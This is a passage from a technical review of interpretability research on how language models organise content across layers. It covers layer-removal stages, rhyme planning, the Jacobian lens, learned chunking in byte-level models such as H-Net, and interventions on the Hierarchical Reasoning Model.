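Finally, they can measure how many dimensions the states in each layer occupy, though neither a high nor a low number is enough to identify an abstract layer. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) finds a high dimension in the middle layers and treats it as a sign that the model is building abstract features. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also places abstraction in the middle layers, but associates it with low-dimensional representations of rules. Both could be right, since a layer might represent many features of a text while using a small number of dimensions for the few rules of a task.

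### Four proposed stages

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed and swapped layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Removing the first layer ruined the predictions, and so did swapping the last two layers of the Pythia models. Removing or swapping other layers preserved 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy. Swapping neighbouring layers did less harm than removing one. In an earlier test, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found that only the first layer was crucial.

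It may seem odd that layers can change places if each builds on the one before. Suppose two neighbouring layers add $f$ and $g$ to the state $x$. In the normal order, the result is

$$x + f(x) + g\big(x + f(x)\big),$$

and in the swapped order it is

$$x + g(x) + f\big(x + g(x)\big).$$

If each layer changes the state only slightly, both are close to $x + f(x) + g(x)$. The swaps therefore suggest that neighbouring layers make small adjustments in a shared format. Over twenty or thirty layers, these adjustments can still add up to a large change.

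Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements and proposed that language models work in four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Removing the first layer is disastrous, and early attention favours the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features of the text from its context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
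| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features and candidates that are no longer useful | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

On this account, the features a person would recognise are easiest to find after the model has assembled its words and before it selects an output. A probe in the last few layers could miss a concept the model used in earlier layers.

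The boundaries between the stages are less certain than the table suggests. Lad and colleagues call them fuzzy and say that several stages can happen at once. Most of their measurements are averages over many tokens, but different kinds of token may go through the layers quite differently. The results of removing layers also don't fully match the detokenization stage, which continues for several layers in many models, even though only the first layer was indispensable. This may be because most words in ordinary text are short enough to need little assembly.

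### Whether deeper means more abstract

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, support dividing the network into two halves. They measured how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B changes the state, relative to the state's size, on ten grade-school maths problems. This ratio fell sharply around the middle of the network. Skipping a layer in the second half still affected the current prediction but had little effect on predictions for later tokens. Logit lens predictions began to match the final output at about the same depth. The second half therefore seems mostly to refine the prediction of the next token rather than build results that later tokens use.

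However, Csordás and colleagues found little sign that the first half of the network progresses from simple to complex ideas. If it did, harder problems should need more layers, and later steps of a calculation should happen in deeper layers. But harder maths problems and questions with more reasoning steps did not use more layers. In a simple arithmetic example, every number remained important until about the middle of the network, regardless of which step needed it.

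They also trained linear maps between the layers of a shallow Qwen model and a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway through one model corresponded to a layer halfway through the other. The deeper model appears to spread similar work over more layers, so an auditor can infer little from a layer's number about how abstract its content is, even within one model family. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar under-use of depth across model sizes, training methods and tasks, but warns that measures of effective depth need better validation.

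Researchers also disagree about where the most abstract content lies. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* finds it in the middle layers, where representations of a rule depend less on its wording. Intervening on the middle components reduced accuracy more than intervening on the outer ones. But *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports weak or inconsistent effects in the lower and middle layers and the clearest abstraction in the higher ones.

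The two papers define abstraction differently, which may explain much of their disagreement. One tests whether a rule's representation persists when the vocabulary changes. The other tests whether a model represents the context of a task in the same arrangement across conditions, so that a decoder trained on some conditions works on others. In the second paper, the context could be decoded even when the model failed to use it for inference, but the consistent arrangement was associated with successful inference. A concept might therefore become readable in one layer and take on a reusable form in another.

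Artificial data avoids some of this ambiguity, because the researchers know which hidden variables generated it. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) trained a transformer on such data. Early in training, the model relied on pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens, and only its first layers were active. By the end, the middle layers encoded the deepest hidden variables and the later layers refined the prediction. This is good evidence that a transformer can form abstract representations in its middle layers without a level designed for them. But the artificial data had a clean hierarchy, which natural text may lack.

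### Planned rhymes

A model that writes rhyming verse is a more concrete example of a level nobody designed. People can plan the last word of a line before writing the rest. An ordinary language model has no module for planning lines, so any such plan would have to form within its usual layers.

Jacopin (2026) recounts in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* how Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, which, like the related sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activity into features. When the first line of a poem ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which it then ended with "rabbit".

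Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the model used this plan by suppressing the features for the planned word and adding one for another word, such as "green". This changed the end of the next line when done at the line break, but had no effect at other tokens. Across 25 poems, the model used the injected word in 70% of cases. The intervention thus shows that the model used a human-legible concept, the planned word, at the line break. However, they found planned-word features in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model does not always plan.

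Later work shows that the result depends on the model. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied rhyming couplets in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained probes on each layer to predict the second rhyme word, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. As a control, they used probes to predict tokens eight places ahead in ordinary text, and these did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. In the couplets, however, probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family.

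They then used activation patching to test whether the models used the rhyme information at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the line break with the one from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model the effect was close to zero, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. These models continued to rely on the last word of the first line, which was enough to determine the rhyme. The line break in these models probably picks up rhyme information through attention without passing it on, so an auditor relying on a probe would look in the wrong place for what determines the rhyme.

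In Gemma-3-27B, the position that controls the rhyme changes with depth, so describing where the model keeps its rhyme requires both a position and a layer. In the early layers, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme, but patching the line break did not. Around layer 30, the effect moved from that word to the line break. Ma and Rui traced much of this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching only these heads' outputs at the line break changed the rhyme 46% of the time. The estimates are based on only five pairs of prompts, though the shift appeared in all of them.

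Jacopin looked for a similar effect in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one test, the prompt contained almost all of a poem's last line, and the intervention suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and added one for "around". The probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million at every token but the last, where it jumped to 46%. Jacopin first described this as a replication of the Claude result, but according to a correction in July 2026, the line break itself has no effect in these models. They choose the rhyme just before writing it, which involves little, if any, planning of the line.

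Other studies suggest that models plan more easily over short distances. *What's the plan?* (2026) steered 23 open models, the smallest with one billion parameters, and changed the rhymes and answers they had planned. For instance, a model that is about to answer "elephant" must first choose "an". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found that larger Qwen-3 models are better at such planning. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

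### A readable band in the middle

Rhyme studies begin with a concept that the researchers expect to find. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for any concept the model might be about to put into words. They replaced the logit lens with a *Jacobian lens*, which allows for the change of format between layers. For each layer $\ell$, they averaged the effect of a small change in the state on the final states at the same and later positions:

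$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The average covers 1,000 varied prompts, so the lens shows what a state generally makes the model more likely to say, rather than the state's effect in one sentence. The lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction in each layer.

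In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, they were words for topics, intermediate results and other ideas that often persisted across many tokens. In the last few layers, they switched to the next token. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the middle layers at a fragment of "crookedly", and the readings in the final layers showed the rest of that word.

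The early readings might be noisy only because the lens fails there. To check, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model a mixture of the input vectors for two countries and measured the resulting states without the lens. In early layers, the state moved gradually from one country to the other as they changed the mixture. From about the layer where the readings became meaningful, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The model's processing does seem to change at this depth. But the transition is more gradual in some models, and readable content could still exist earlier in a form the lens misses.

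Interventions showed that the model uses some of this content. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate fact, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Changing a planned rhyme from "fight" to "light" also changed the words before it, from "the coming fight" to "morning light".

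These directions never account for more than 10% of the variance in the model's states. For unspoken intermediate facts, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation into the part the lens could express and the much larger remainder. Swapping the expressible part changed the answer on 61% of questions, while swapping the remainder changed it on 28%. When they also prevented the remainder from affecting the lens directions, swapping it changed the answer on only 6%, so the answers to these questions depended mostly on the small expressible part.

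Ordinary prediction depended on it much less. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage with a question or instruction, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" only at the tokens of that question or instruction. The model named the wrong language when asked, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both tasks, so even in the right layers, a readable concept may be essential for one task and irrelevant to another.

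A word in the lens may also stand for a broader category. After a model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". A few animals later, it showed nearly all 80 animals on the list, including those the model had not yet read. The directions for these words seem to represent the category together, so "whale" can appear in the lens even if the text never mentioned a whale.

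Every direction the method uses corresponds to a vocabulary token, so the method favours human words. It can find nameable content, but it can't show that the rest of the module is organised in nameable terms. Most of the evidence also comes from Anthropic's models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces only a small example on an open model.

For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7" in Claude Opus 4.5, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively greater depths, and activation patching confirmed the order. This conflicts with Csordás and colleagues' finding that later steps of a calculation don't use deeper layers, which came from measuring how long each input token stayed important in a much smaller Llama model. The models, problems and methods all differ, so running both tests on the same model would be the best way to resolve the disagreement.

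### Layers inside a sentence-level module

The Large Concept Model's sentence level contains a deep transformer that reads sentence vectors and predicts the next one. If this transformer behaves like those that process tokens, its early layers may relate each sentence to its neighbours, its middle layers may represent the topic or argument, and its late layers may assemble the next SONAR vector. The layers of H-Net's main network, which processes chunks, could differ in a similar way. Vectors at the same designed level would then represent different kinds of things at different layers. This is an inference, because all the layer-by-layer studies described above used models that process tokens.

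There are reasons to expect these layers to differ from those of a model that predicts tokens. A SONAR vector already summarises a whole sentence, so the first layers have no word fragments to join, although they may need to reconnect long sentences that the splitter has cut. At the output, the model produces 1,024 numbers instead of choosing from a vocabulary, so the neurons that promote or suppress single tokens have no direct equivalent. The diffusion versions also remove noise from each prediction over 40 steps, so the same layer might do different work at the start and end of that process. A planning module that updates repeatedly might also do different work from one update to the next.

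Most of the methods would transfer easily. Researchers could train probes for topic, sentiment and sentence length on every layer, or remove and swap layers and measure how much worse the predicted sentence gets. The nearest equivalent of the logit lens would be to pass an intermediate state through the model's final linear map and decode the result with SONAR. Readable output would need careful checking, because SONAR's decoder can turn even a poor vector into a plausible sentence. Activation patching would be a better test. If copying the middle-layer state for "Dave is nice." into another document made the model portray Dave as nice in the next sentence, while copying the early or late state did not, that would show that the middle layers of the sentence level hold meaning that the label "sentence" doesn't describe.

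## Comparing byte-level models with and without a designed word level

Byte-level language models are the closest thing to matched networks with and without a designed level. They read text as bytes, so their input has no word-like units, but only some have a stage for larger units.

### From bytes to chunks and back

A flat byte-level transformer gives each byte a vector and passes all the vectors through every layer, as an ordinary transformer does with tokens. This requires a vocabulary of only 256 entries, but it makes the input much longer. GPT-2's tokenizer averages about 4.6 bytes per token on English web text, so a flat byte model processes about 4.6 times as many positions for the same text.

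Hierarchical models reduce this cost by running most of their layers on a shorter sequence. The one-stage H-Net that Hwang and colleagues compared with flat models works as follows:

1. An encoder with four layers computes a vector for every byte.
2. A router decides where to cut the text, and the model keeps one vector per chunk.
3. The main network, a transformer with 22 layers, processes only these vectors.
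4. The model copies each result to all the byte positions up to the next cut and adds back the detail from the encoder.
5. A decoder with four layers predicts the next byte.

### Three rules for cutting text

SpaceByte, an earlier hierarchical model, splits text at spaces and similar characters such as punctuation marks. This rule needs no training, but it doesn't work for languages written without spaces.

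The Byte Latent Transformer, from Pagnoni and colleagues, uses a separate small byte-level model to decide where to cut. At each position $t$, the small model gives a probability to every possible next byte $b$. Its uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities:

$$H_t = -\sum_b p(b \mid x_{<t})\,\log_2 p(b \mid x_{<t}).$$

In the simplest version, a new chunk starts wherever $H_t$ rises above a chosen threshold.

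H-Net learns its cuts together with the rest of the model. From the encoder's vector $\hat x_t$ for each byte, it computes a query $q_t = W_q\hat x_t$ and a key $k_t = W_k\hat x_t$, and compares each query with the key of the previous byte:

$$p_t = \frac12\left(1 - \frac{q_t \cdot k_{t-1}}{\|q_t\|\,\|k_{t-1}\|}\right).$$

H-Net cuts where $p_t$ is at least 0.5, which happens when the cosine is zero or negative. A cosine of 0.8 between two letters inside a word gives $p_t = 0.1$ and no cut, while a cosine of −0.6 at the following space gives $p_t = 0.8$ and a cut.

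The table applies these rules by hand to "Dave thanked the nurses.", with underscores for spaces. For the uncertainty rule, suppose the small model's uncertainty is 4 bits before "thanked" and "nurses", 2.5 bits after the "th" of "thanked" and the "n" of "nurses", and below 2 bits everywhere else. The H-Net rows are guesses at the model's output, based on the patterns Hwang and colleagues report.

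| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Words | Dave / thanked / the / nurses |
| Morphemes (smallest meaningful parts) | Dave / thank / ed / the / nurse / s |
| Spaces | Dave_ / thanked_ / the_ / nurses. |
| Uncertainty above 2 bits | Dave_ / th / anked_the_ / n / urses. |
| Uncertainty above 3 bits | Dave_ / thanked_the_ / nurses. |
| H-Net, one stage | Dave_ / thanked_ / the_ / nurses. |
| H-Net, second of two stages | Dave_ / thanked_ / the_nurses. |

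None of the rules separates "ed" from "thank" or "s" from "nurse". The uncertainty rule with the lower threshold leaves fragments that mean nothing to a person. The higher threshold produces much tidier chunks from the same predictions, but "thanked the" is still not a phrase because "the" belongs with "nurses".

### What the compression target decides

Without further pressure, a learned router might keep nearly every byte or almost none. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a penalty that steers H-Net towards one cut in every $N$ bytes:

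$$L_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{N}{N-1}\big((N-1)FG + (1-F)(1-G)\big),$$

where $F$ is the fraction of bytes with a cut and $G$ is the average of $p_t$. Neither quantity depends on where the cuts fall. Owodunni, Okocha and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models*, use a simpler penalty with the same property. It is zero as long as cuts make up between 26.1% and 33.3% of the bytes.

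A compression target alone would therefore produce about the right number of cuts, but in arbitrary places. If one byte in six ends a word and a model cuts at random after one byte in six, only about a sixth of its cuts will fall at the end of a word. The target does make the average chunk about as long as the average word. Hwang and colleagues set H-Net's target to 6 bytes per chunk, and chunks that end at spaces averaged 6.0 bytes in their English data.

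The one-stage model's chunks averaged 4.8 bytes, close to the 4.6 of GPT-2's tokenizer. This length partly reflects how heavily Hwang and colleagues weighted the penalty, although they present it as something H-Net arrives at naturally. In *SOMBRERO*, Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026) trained an H-Net with the same weight and a target of 5 bytes, and its chunks averaged 3.95 bytes. A larger weight raised the average to 4.97. A word-like chunk length is therefore weak evidence that a model has discovered words.

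The target can also affect which units emerge. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) compares a fixed target with one that adapts during training. In an example selected for the paper, the fixed-target model cuts "checking" after "ch" and breaks "model" into three chunks, while the adaptive one keeps both words whole. This is only one example, but the fixed-target model is a 1.3-billion-parameter H-Net, so the method does not guarantee word-sized chunks.

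Within the target, the positions of the cuts depend on what helps the model predict bytes and on the form of the router. Hwang and colleagues chose to compare neighbours because they expected similarity to drop where the context or meaning changes. Neitemeier and colleagues give a simpler explanation for why this works. Random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular, so every $p_t$ starts near 0.5 and the router can make confident decisions only after the encoder has learned something useful. After changing how the model spreads its chunk vectors back over the bytes, they could replace the comparison with a simple score for each byte, and the model predicted almost as well (0.6578 bits per byte, against 0.6571 with the comparison). The router apparently doesn't need to detect a change between neighbours to find good places to cut.

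### Agreement with words and morphemes

Hwang and colleagues illustrate H-Net's boundaries on sample text but did not score them. In these illustrations, the one-stage model cuts mostly at spaces, much like SpaceByte, without being given that rule. When they removed the spaces from a passage, the model often still cut between words, so it doesn't rely only on the space character.

For Persian, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2025), in *H-NET++*, compared cuts with morpheme boundaries that people had marked in 2,000 sentences. They report precision (the share of the model's cuts that match a marked boundary), recall (the share of marked boundaries that the model finds) and the F1 score that combines them:

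| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaByte (fixed chunks) | 35.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| ByT5 (flat) | 48.7 | 56.2 | 52.3 |
| Original H-Net | 71.2 | 65.8 | 68.4 |
| H-Net++ | 76.3 | 71.5 | 73.8 |

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama say that H-Net++ learned this without explicit supervision on morphemes. But its training loss includes a term that rewards cuts at the boundaries found by a rule-based morpheme analyser, so at least some of its advantage over the original H-Net may come from that term. The original H-Net's 68.4 is probably better evidence of what a model learns from predicting bytes.

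Even that score needs a comparison with simply cutting at spaces. Suppose the marked boundaries include the ends of words, and a word has 1.6 morphemes on average. Cutting at every space would then give perfect precision and a recall of $1/1.6 = 62.5\%$, for an F1 of

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.625}{1 + 0.625} \approx 0.77.$$

This would score higher than both versions of H-Net without finding any boundaries inside words. The true figure for Persian could be quite different because its spacing is less regular than English spacing. Without it, though, the scores are hard to interpret.

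The evaluation also lists the fixed chunks as finding 27.8% of the morpheme boundaries, but chunks of 256 bytes should find only a few percent. H-Net++ is inconsistent in the examples, keeping *daneshgah* ("university") whole in one place and splitting it into *danesh* and *gah* in another.

*H+ Embedding* (2026), a study of phrases in search queries, shows how much a random baseline can matter. Its trained model scored about 0.90 for agreement with a person's boundaries, but random cuts with the same chunk lengths scored 0.73. Chance agreement is much higher here than for bytes, presumably because only the gaps between words can be boundaries, and many of them are. Two people who marked the same queries agreed at only 0.44, so the human reference was uncertain. Agreement with the human boundaries was also almost uncorrelated with the quality of search results (a correlation of 0.007).

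Neitemeier and colleagues avoid human labels and measure whether chunks start where the text is hard to predict:

$$B = \frac{\text{average surprisal just after a cut}}{\text{average surprisal over all bytes}}.$$

The SOMBRERO paper uses a score, $B$, that is higher when a model's cuts come before bytes with high surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the byte that came next. Cutting every five bytes gives $B = 1.00$. The paper's H-Net scored only 1.19, which doesn't fit well with the idea that H-Net learns to cut where prediction is hard, although $B$ would also miss cuts one byte away from the difficult spot. The paper's own model, SOMBRERO, scored 3.04 with the help of a loss that rewards cuts before surprising bytes. It also predicted text slightly better than H-Net (0.657 bits per byte against 0.670).

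With about 2.2 billion parameters each, SOMBRERO and H-Net predicted text equally well (0.613 bits per byte), even though $B$ was 3.1 for SOMBRERO and 2.0 for H-Net. Neitemeier and colleagues suspect that stronger encoders and decoders make the exact position of the cuts less important. If so, there may be many good ways to cut a text, and training may push larger models less strongly toward the one people would choose.

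### What a chunk's vector can contain

Even perfect agreement on boundaries would not show what the chunk vectors encode. H-Net keeps the encoder's vector at the byte where it cuts and discards the others in the chunk, rather than averaging them. The encoder reads from left to right, so this vector can contain information from any earlier byte but no later one. In "Dave thanked the nurses.", the vector at the space after "thanked" could represent that word, that Dave did the thanking, or little more than that a word has just ended.

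Hwang and colleagues describe a mismatch of this kind in an illustration with the words "new product!". If the model makes an uncertain cut inside "product", just before "ct!", they expect the next vector to encode "duct!" instead of only the letters after the cut. After the main network, H-Net deliberately mixes the results for neighbouring chunks:

$$\bar z_t = P_t\,\hat z_t + (1 - P_t)\,\bar z_{t-1},$$

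where $\hat z_t$ is the result for chunk $t$ and $P_t$ is the router's score for the cut. At $P_t = 0.5$, half of what the decoder receives comes from earlier chunks. This helps training because it softens the effect of bad cuts, but it also means that a picture of the boundaries is an unreliable guide to which text each vector describes.

Researchers could test what the chunk vectors contain by training probes to predict the current word, its part of speech and the words before it. They could then compare the scores with those of the same probes on a flat model's vectors at the same bytes. Replacing the vector for "thanked" with the one for "helped" would show whether the main network uses that vector as a word.

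Haltiuk (2026), in *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries*, proposes that a model's cuts and its knowledge of language may be almost independent. The proposal uses Bolmo, a byte-level model that its developers made by converting an ordinary language model. Bolmo's output vocabulary contains each byte twice, once as a plain byte and once as a byte that ends a chunk. Its output is therefore a joint distribution $p(b, m)$ over the next byte $b$ and a boundary marker $m$, and summing over one variable leaves the distribution for the other:

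$$p(b) = \sum_m p(b, m), \qquad p(m) = \sum_b p(b, m).$$

Haltiuk plans two experiments. The first would train a Bolmo model to match another Bolmo model's byte predictions and check whether it acquires that model's abilities while keeping its own cuts. The second would retrain the cuts while holding the byte predictions fixed. Haltiuk expects the second to be harder, because new cuts change the input to the main network.

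So far, this is a hypothesis. Haltiuk reports preliminary measurements without figures, including that Bolmo's cuts barely differ from those of the tokenizer it replaced. This suggests that a byte-level model can easily learn a given set of boundaries, whether or not they match human units. The larger H-Net and SOMBRERO perform equally well, which also fits the hypothesis. But those models learned their cuts and predictions together, so the result doesn't show that cuts can change without affecting predictions, or the reverse. If the hypothesis holds, an auditor could infer little from a model's cuts about what it has learned.

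### Scores with and without a word level

In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained flat and hierarchical models from scratch with the same number of layers and on the same text. All the hierarchical models split the text at whitespace. Their word-level layers update only one position per word, while their byte-level layers update every position. Edman and Fraser varied the number and placement of the word-level layers.

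They tested the models mainly on CUTE, a benchmark of simple operations such as spelling a word or deleting, inserting and swapping letters. After general training, one copy of each model trained only on CUTE examples, and another on ordinary text with 1% CUTE examples mixed in. These are some of the results for models with 24 layers:

| Arrangement | CUTE only | Mixed with text | Average | Training speed |
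|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers byte-level | 97.5 | 55.8 | 76.6 | 1.00 |
| 12 word-level layers, late | 91.7 | 51.2 | 71.5 | 1.51 |
| 12 word-level layers, alternating with byte-level | 95.9 | 43.1 | 69.5 | 1.51 |
| 12 word-level layers, in the middle | 94.3 | 40.7 | 67.5 | 1.51 |
| 12 word-level layers, early | 96.3 | 30.5 | 63.4 | 1.51 |
| 18 word-level layers, early | 92.0 | 17.8 | 54.9 | 2.04 |
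| Ordinary tokens | 46.4 | 33.1 | 39.7 | 3.21 |

The flat model had the highest average of all the models tested at this size with 12 layers. The best place for word-level layers is less clear. Placing them early worked better than placing them late in models with 12 layers, but worse in models with 24. Edman and Fraser recommend alternating the two kinds of layers, partly because the alternating model seemed to improve by 55.4 points with scale. But the paper's tables are inconsistent about which of two small models scored 12.7 and which scored 26.4. If the alternating model scored 26.4, the improvement was 41.7 points.

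They also tested attention and the feed-forward networks separately. A 12-layer model with ten word-level layers scored 0 after training only on CUTE. Moving just the feed-forward networks in those layers back to the byte level raised the score to 1.4, while moving just the attention back raised it to 64.0. Letter tasks evidently need attention between individual bytes.

These results concern spelling, so they don't show whether the word-level vectors hold word meanings. The hierarchical models' difficulties are consistent with vectors that summarise a word and drop its letters, but a vector without the letters doesn't necessarily hold the word's meaning. On three general language benchmarks, the 12-layer flat model averaged 41.2 and the hierarchical models averaged 37.7 to 40.5, so the word level brought no obvious benefit there either.

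Hierarchy does save time and memory. With 18 of the 24 layers at the word level, training was about twice as fast and used less than half the memory, and text generation was 1.87 times as fast. Edman and Fraser studied only English and trained on at most four billion words, so the gap might close with more data. They expect different results in languages such as Chinese, which has shorter words and many more characters. They did not test learned or uncertainty-based cuts.

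Hwang and colleagues found the opposite, because they matched the models on computation per byte instead of layers. This gave their flat transformer only 210 million parameters, while H-Net had 680 million. The flat transformer needed 0.859 bits per byte, against 0.755 for H-Net, and averaged 44.1% on general benchmarks, against 53.6%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, found that their flat byte model predicted text better than a token-based model with the same number of parameters, but worse than one trained with the same amount of computation. Larger units therefore seem to help mainly by reducing the computation needed.

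If so, the units may not need to be words. Hwang and colleagues also tested a version of H-Net that groups every six bytes regardless of content. It reached 0.780 bits per byte, which is about three-quarters of the way from the flat transformer's score to that of the H-Net with learned cuts. Neitemeier and colleagues found a much larger penalty for fixed chunks (0.889 against 0.670) on a mixture of English, German, code and mathematics, so how much sensible boundaries matter may depend on the text and the design.

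### How flat byte models assemble words

Few studies have looked at how flat byte models form words internally, and Wang and colleagues' is the most direct so far. They asked a one-billion-parameter model to copy strings of English words with the spaces removed, and recorded which earlier bytes it attended to while writing each letter. In the middle layers, attention concentrated near the ends of words, and the model attended to the same position while writing several letters in a row. This suggests that the vector at that position contained information about the whole word, much as the vector at a word's last fragment does in the token-based models that Busigin and Pinter studied.

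To test whether such summaries are enough for later processing, they used a smaller byte model to divide text into spans of about four bytes, as the Byte Latent Transformer does. Without retraining the model being tested, they replaced its byte vectors in some layers with one average per span, then expanded the results back to bytes. The model did almost as well as before when they did this in layers 21 to 27 of its 28, but much worse when the averaging started before about layer 17. A token-based model did badly almost wherever they tried the averaging.

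This is decent evidence that the later layers don't need a separate vector for every byte, but it doesn't show that the spans have to be words. Csordás and colleagues found that the later layers of many transformers mostly refine the next prediction, so averaging may do little harm there for reasons unrelated to words. Testing spans of the same length with random boundaries would help separate these explanations. The token-based model is also hard to compare, because averaging four tokens would usually merge several words.

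The model's architecture has no word level, but its input and training encouraged it to combine neighbouring bytes. Wang and colleagues gave it extra input vectors for short sequences of bytes, and for the first 30% of training it read averages of four bytes and predicted the next four as a group. Repeating the copying test with nonsense strings, and on a model without these aids, would show how much the result depends on real words.

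Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger causal evidence from a related case in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They gave ordinary token-based models their input one character at a time and checked whether they could recover the usual tokens from the internal states. For each layer, they compared the states with the model's table of input vectors and counted a token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position. At the best layer, they recovered about 96% of the tokens in Gemma 2 9B, 51–55% in Qwen2.5 7B and 56–71% in Llama 3.2 3B.

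Yang and colleagues then removed the direction for each token from the states at its characters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions dropped substantially when the removal started in the early layers, but hardly at all when it started later. Blocking attention between the characters of a token in the first five layers reduced recovery of the token. The models therefore appear to rebuild their usual tokens in the early layers and then use them.

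However, the amount of recovery did not reliably predict how well a model handled single characters. Llama recovered more than Qwen but lost 31 to 36 percentage points of accuracy, while Qwen lost only 2 to 9. The timing of recovery may matter more, since Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers. These models were also recovering tokens they had learned in training. A flat byte model has no token table, so researchers would need another way to identify its units, such as the copying test or a dictionary learned from its vectors.

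## Interventions on models with a designed planning level

Researchers can test a planning level as they test a word level, by comparing networks with and without one. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) also allows a more direct test. Wang and colleagues designed it with a high-level module intended for planning and a low-level module intended for detailed computation. HRM has only 27 million parameters and solves puzzles with known answers, so several groups have overwritten its internal states mid-puzzle and measured the effect on the answer.

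### Two states for one grid

HRM reads a puzzle as a grid and outputs the completed grid. An input network first turns the puzzle into vectors $\tilde x$. At every time step $i$, the low-level module updates its state $z_L$ from its own previous state, the current high-level state $z_H$ and the puzzle:

$$z_L^i = f_L\big(z_L^{i-1},\, z_H^{i-1},\, \tilde x\big).$$

The high-level module computes $z_H^i = f_H(z_H^{i-1}, z_L^i)$ only at every $T$-th step. It receives information about the puzzle only through the low-level state, but the answer comes from the high-level state alone.

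*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) notes that Wang and colleagues used $T = 2$ in all their experiments, so the "slow" module updates half as often as the fast one. The two levels also have the same spatial resolution. In the released models studied in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026), each level's state has one vector of 512 numbers for every cell of the grid. That makes 81 high-level vectors for a Sudoku and 900 for a 30-by-30 maze, and no single vector stands for a subgoal such as "finish the top row".

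A *segment* consists of two high-level updates and four low-level ones. HRM runs up to 16 segments on a puzzle, each starting from the final states of the previous one. After every segment during training, the output network turns the high-level state into a grid, and the loss compares this grid with the finished solution. No part of the loss rewards an intermediate plan. Training therefore strongly favors a high-level state that holds a draft of the answer.

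### Taking the planning level out

In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested HRM on a benchmark of grid puzzles in which each task has its own hidden rule. The team replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning of its settings. The two models did equally well with a single segment, and HRM led with more segments, but it also used more computation.

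Repeating the segments mattered much more. Going from one segment to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 segments scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single segment, even when both used only one segment to answer.

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the high-level module and gave the low-level module eight layers, to match the original's two modules of four layers each. This version performed similarly to the original or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

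Rodrigues and Kang trained single-state models on very hard Sudokus. A transformer that repeatedly updated one state solved 51.4% of the test puzzles, slightly more than HRM, while a transformer that made a single pass solved at most 0.4%. The lead over HRM is weak evidence, because it comes from the best of several training checkpoints scored on the same test puzzles, and another checkpoint from the same run solved only 25.4%. But solving half the puzzles with one state shows that the task does not require two levels.

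Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model replaces HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network, but it keeps two states and updates one more often than the other. On the same kind of Sudoku, it solved 87.4% of the puzzles with 5 million parameters, compared with 55.0% for HRM. Giving each state its own network doubled the number of parameters and lowered the score to 82.4%.

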